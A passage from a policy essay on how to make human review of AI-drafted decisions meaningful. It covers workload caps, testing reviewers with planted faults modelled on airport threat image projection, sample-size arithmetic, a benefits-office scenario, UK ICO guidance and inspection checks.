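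A cap also keeps a careful laboratory from losing business to a cheaper one that works its staff harder, as would the national limits that Lexa wants for radiologists. A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a requirement for "adequate time" because an inspector can check it by calculation, without arguing about what is adequate.

The argument against the cap is that people soon forget how rough the number was. Supervisors gave nearly everyone the maximum as a personal limit, and the FDA based its weights for machine-assisted slides on the same figure of 100. A laboratory at 95 units can say it complies with federal law, and a patient would reasonably take this to mean that the pace is safe, but the experiments suggest that screeners may already be missing more at around 80. On this view, the cap does harm by making a doubtful workload look official, whereas a laboratory without a cap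 would at least have to defend its own choice.

That objection is convincing about how regulators should describe a cap, but it is a much weaker reason to have none. Before 1988 laboratories had to defend their own choices, and some chose 200. A cap needs a deadline for reconsidering it and a requirement to retest it when a new machine changes the work. Birdsong made a similar request in 2012, for a process that could change the limits within a reasonable time when good evidence appeared.

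For AI outputs, deciding how to count reviews would be harder than setting a limit on them. A doctor can approve an AI-drafted letter after reading only the draft or after checking it against the patient's record, much as a cytology screener can review only the selected fields or the whole slide. If both kinds of review count equally, an employer can fit more letters into the day by discouraging full checks. If full checks count for more, a doctor who does them reaches the limit sooner. A cap on letters would therefore also need a minimum share of full checks, preferably on letters chosen at random so that nobody can meet the minimum with easy ones.

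## Testing reviewers instead of specifying their conditions

A cap on AI-drafted letters needs weights for different kinds of review, as the cytology formula does. A regulator could avoid setting those weights by requiring employers to hide known errors, or seeded faults, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find enough of them without rejecting too many sound cases, how long they took and what screen they used matter much less.

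### How airports plant weapons in x-ray images

Airports call this threat image projection. Software merges a stored x-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness to the bag's contents. It does this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software inserted the weapon. If it did, the picture disappears and the screener has to inspect the bag again, in case it also contains a real weapon. If it didn't, staff search the bag.

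A screener's score is the share of fictional weapons they detect. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. The fictional weapons are also meant to counter the prevalence effect, and they give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores reflect the detection of real weapons. They analysed 1.2 million fictional weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

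Screeners found only 79% of the real items but a larger share of the fictional ones. Scores on fictional items are therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners or follow them over time, but they overstate the share of real items that screeners find. A regulator who set a pass mark of 90% on planted faults couldn't promise that reviewers would catch 90% of real ones.

The system also couldn't measure false alarms, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. This gap would matter more in an office, where a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything that looked slightly odd, so the employer would have to include some cases it knows to be sound.

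### How many planted faults a test needs

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults has a score of 90%, but the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. To tell a catch rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the number of faults needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For catch rates of 90% and 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 faults for each condition, such as a morning shift and a night shift. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 680 per condition. Checking one reviewer against a fixed pass mark takes fewer, and about 100 faults are enough to show that someone with a true catch rate of 80% falls short of 90%.

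If 3% of cases contain a planted fault, a reviewer has to review about 6,700 cases to encounter 200 planted faults. Someone who reviews 200 cases a day would need about 33 working days, while a specialist who reviews ten a week would need about 13 years. The employer could plant faults in a fifth of the specialist's cases, but the test would still take nearly two years, and two of the specialist's ten cases each week would be fake.

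Buser and colleagues approached the question through *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On average, screeners had to see 125 fictional weapons for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. Reliability rises to 0.82 with 250 weapons, but only to 0.90 with 500. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and 82% of screeners in the last six months of the study had seen too few images to reach that level. Average scores had risen so high by then that good and very good screeners were hard to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may just have learned to recognize the pictures.

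### Planting faults in AI outputs

An employer could plant a fault in an AI-drafted decision by taking a case that experts have already settled and changing one thing in the draft, such as the income limit or a deadline. The case is then added to the queue in the usual format. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software must withdraw the case before the decision takes effect, and should then show the reviewer what the fault was.

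In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes using planted faults to test people who oversee AI in software security, along with two other measures. One compares the median review time with the time available, and the other compares how often reviewers override the AI with how often it is wrong. The measures work best together. If a low override rate suggests that reviewers are missing errors, a low catch rate on planted faults can confirm it, and the review times may help explain it. Ghanem also proposes occasionally testing reviewers without the AI to see whether they can still do the task themselves.

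*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar test as an option. In "mystery shopping", an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI. The ICO also expects a log of overrides and the reasons for them. Neither Ghanem nor the toolkit sets a pass mark for reviewers.

Any pass mark would depend heavily on which faults are planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. With equally good reviewers, an employer who planted only large errors could therefore report nearly twice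 the catch rate of one who planted only small ones. Someone other than the employer should choose the faults, or at least set the mix of easy and hard ones.

The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. People also struggle to notice what a text leaves out. Omissions are easy to plant because the employer only has to delete a sentence.

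### Faults that nobody can plant

Planted faults may still differ from the ones the AI makes. Ghanem suggests measuring the difference as a ratio:

ratio = share of the AI's own faults that reviewers miss ÷ share of planted faults that they miss

If reviewers miss 10% of planted faults but 30% of the AI's own, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3, and the test makes reviewers look much better than they are. Estimating the miss rate for the AI's own faults takes a lot of work, because experts would have to thoroughly recheck a random sample of decisions. If 1% of the drafts were faulty, they would need to recheck about 5,000 to find 50 faults.

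Some serious faults appear only across many cases, so an employer can't test whether reviewers notice them by planting an error in one file. If an AI system recommends refusing slightly too many applicants from one ethnic group, for example, each refusal may look defensible. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers may not agree on which outputs are wrong. They add that experiments on reviewers need specialist staff and that their results may not apply in other workplaces. An organisation might also have to repeat the experiments after each software update or change of personnel.

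An employer also cannot test reviewers by planting a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, and a good score on familiar faults is only weak evidence that reviewers would notice an unfamiliar one.

### Reviewers who recognise the tests

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images into which software had inserted weapons. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. A screener who learns to look for guns that float or pass through a shoe can get a high score without getting better at finding real guns.

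Reviewers could recognize planted letters and decisions just as easily, for instance by an old date or an applicant who appears nowhere else in the records. Reviewers who share an office will also warn each other. Employers can reduce the problem by retiring each planted fault after a few uses and basing new ones on errors the AI has made.

Expecting tests does no harm as long as reviewers can't tell which cases are tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose programs contained planted faults. One fault made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants resolved 27.8% of the faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They may have become better at checking or started to expect planted faults. Either change would be welcome in daily work if it lasted.

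Another option is to count real faults discovered later, which reviewers can't recognise as a test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-written work, how serious they are, how long they took to discover, and what sort of human review the work received. This avoids the problem of imitating real faults, but every fault recorded has already got past review, and faults that nobody discovers are missed.

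### Four hundred decisions a day

Suppose an office has to sign off 400 AI-drafted decisions on benefit claims a day. Its two reviewers each have 6.5 hours for review, or 780 minutes in total, which allows 1.95 minutes per decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, they can check 156 decisions a day, leaving 244 without a proper check. Checking all 400 properly would take slightly more than five reviewers.

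| Kind of rule | What the office must do | What happens to the other 244 | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent person | Use qualified reviewers who have authority to overrule the AI | Reviewers probably rush all 400 | Reviewers take the blame, and claimants suffer the missed errors |
| Minimum conditions | Allow five minutes per decision, or 78 decisions per reviewer | They wait, unless the office hires four more reviewers | The employer if it hires, otherwise the claimants |
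| Measured catch rate | Show that reviewers catch enough planted faults at their real pace | They go out if reviewers pass at 1.95 minutes, and wait if they fail | The employer pays for testing, and claimants suffer the errors missed before the results arrive |
| No reliance on individual approval | Justify using the AI, check a sample and let people contest decisions | They take effect unchecked | Claimants, who have to notice errors and appeal |

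If reviewers must spend a minimum time on each decision, the backlog grows by 1,220 decisions a week. After four weeks, the two reviewers would need 31 working days to clear it, even if no new claims arrived. The rule therefore also needs a limit on waiting times, or the office can comply by making claimants wait for their money.

Letting the 244 go out unchecked could be worse than rushing. Assume that 20 of the 400 drafts are faulty and that the chance of finding a fault rises with time as in the earlier search model, with a ceiling of 90% and a τ of two minutes. Rushing all 400 catches about 11 faults. Checking a random 156 for five minutes each catches about six, because most of the faults are in the drafts that nobody opens. But if reviewers need the first minute and a half just to open and read the claim, rushing catches about four faults, and the five-minute checks still catch about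 six. These numbers are invented, but an office can't know which policy is better without measuring how its reviewers' catch rate depends on time.

The employer's own interests may not lead it to check enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search and finds that it isn't worth the time when the AI's error rate is below

time to find a fault ÷ (cost of a missed fault − cost of repairing a found one)

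If finding a fault takes an average of five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with a missed one takes 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. But if the office spends only 60 of those 600 minutes and claimants spend the rest, the office's own threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. An office whose AI is wrong 5% of the time would then save itself work by approving everything unread.

A catch-rate rule corrects this only after a delay. If the office plants 12 faults a day, it needs 17 working days to reach 200, and by then it has issued 6,800 real decisions. If 5% of the drafts were faulty and reviewers caught 56% of the faults, as the search model predicts at 1.95 minutes, about 150 wrong decisions would go out in that time. Testing reviewers on old cases before the system goes live would prevent much of this.

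UK data protection law restricts the fourth option. ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) treats a significant decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved in it, and says that "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient". The 244 unchecked decisions would therefore count as solely automated. The office could still issue them, but only within the law's restrictions and with safeguards for claimants. Rushing might not avoid these duties, because all 400 decisions could then count as solely automated. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* warns that this may happen if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

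### How inspectors could check each condition

A minimum condition can take several forms, and each has its own loopholes.

| Condition | How an inspector could check it | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Open random cases at a reviewer's desk and look for the records behind each draft | Put the records several clicks away, or open them without reading |
| Device | Compare the device logged at each approval with a permitted list | Control the office computer from a phone |
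| Volume | Divide the number of approvals by the hours on the rota | Bundle several decisions into one "case", or use a colleague's account |
| Breaks | Look for gaps in the approval log | Fill the break with other screen work |
| Power to reject | Read performance targets, and trace what happened to rejected drafts | Send a rejected draft to other reviewers until one approves it |
| Logging | Compare log entries with the case files and interview reviewers | Paste in stock reasons, or leave a case open while doing something else |

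Volume is the easiest condition to check, because an inspector needs only two numbers and a definition of a case. Checking access to evidence takes a visit, but access is hard to fake for long because the inspector can see whether the records are on the screen. Their presence doesn't show that reviewers read them. Logging does little by itself to improve accuracy, but an inspector needs it to check the volume, the breaks and the device.

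The power to reject is probably the hardest condition to judge from documents. The ICO says reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the AI, and that policies and training alone can't create this confidence. The software can also limit this power. If approval takes one click and rejection takes ten minutes of forms, rejecting 20 of the 400 drafts would take 200 of the office's 780 minutes. An inspector could plant a few faulty drafts, then see how long a rejection takes and whether it stands.

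Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a similar choice between checklists, which are cheap but may lead inspectors to approve useless oversight, and experiments, which measure whether oversight works but cost much more. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. In the benefits office, an inspector could start with the approval log, and would have good reason to order a test if it showed 400 approvals in 780 minutes.

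### Safeguards other than approving every decision

Supporters of the fourth view would object that inspections and tests both try to preserve a safeguard that is wrong for some uses. Two people may never be able to check 400 decisions a day, and some automated actions have to happen faster than anyone can read a request. Ghanem argues that when there are many actions, approving each one catches fewer faults than setting limits in advance and auditing a sample of the actions within them. Ghanem's approach suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as a temporary block on a suspicious internet address. Refusing someone's benefits is much harder to reverse, because their rent may fall due before an appeal succeeds.

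Some faults also need a different kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who look for patterns across many outputs over days or weeks. Only the second group is likely to find a bias against one ethnic group.

An organisation that wants to stop checking every case first needs good evidence that the AI is reliable. If n audited drafts contain no faults, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Lijo calculates that 352 clean drafts in a row are needed to show that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The benefits office could audit 3,000 drafts in about 19 working days, but it would have to audit more if it found a single fault, and start again with each new version of the AI.

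After that, reviewers could spend their time on the riskiest cases. How many cases they could skip depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other. In the benefits office, the first system would require 157 reviews a day, just over the reviewers' capacity, and the second would require 118, leaving them more than three hours to spare.

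Some of that time should go to cases the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefits in the United States. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the target if the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect, but 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed, the number fell from 27 to 25.

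Claimants would also need protection. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, lets employers choose between involving a person in each decision and automating decisions with other safeguards. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), these safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Handling these requests would also take reviewers' time. If a tenth of the 244 claimants contested their decisions, five-minute checks would take about two hours a day, and proper appeals would probably take longer. Claimants who didn't realise their decision was wrong wouldn't contest it, so no one would check it.
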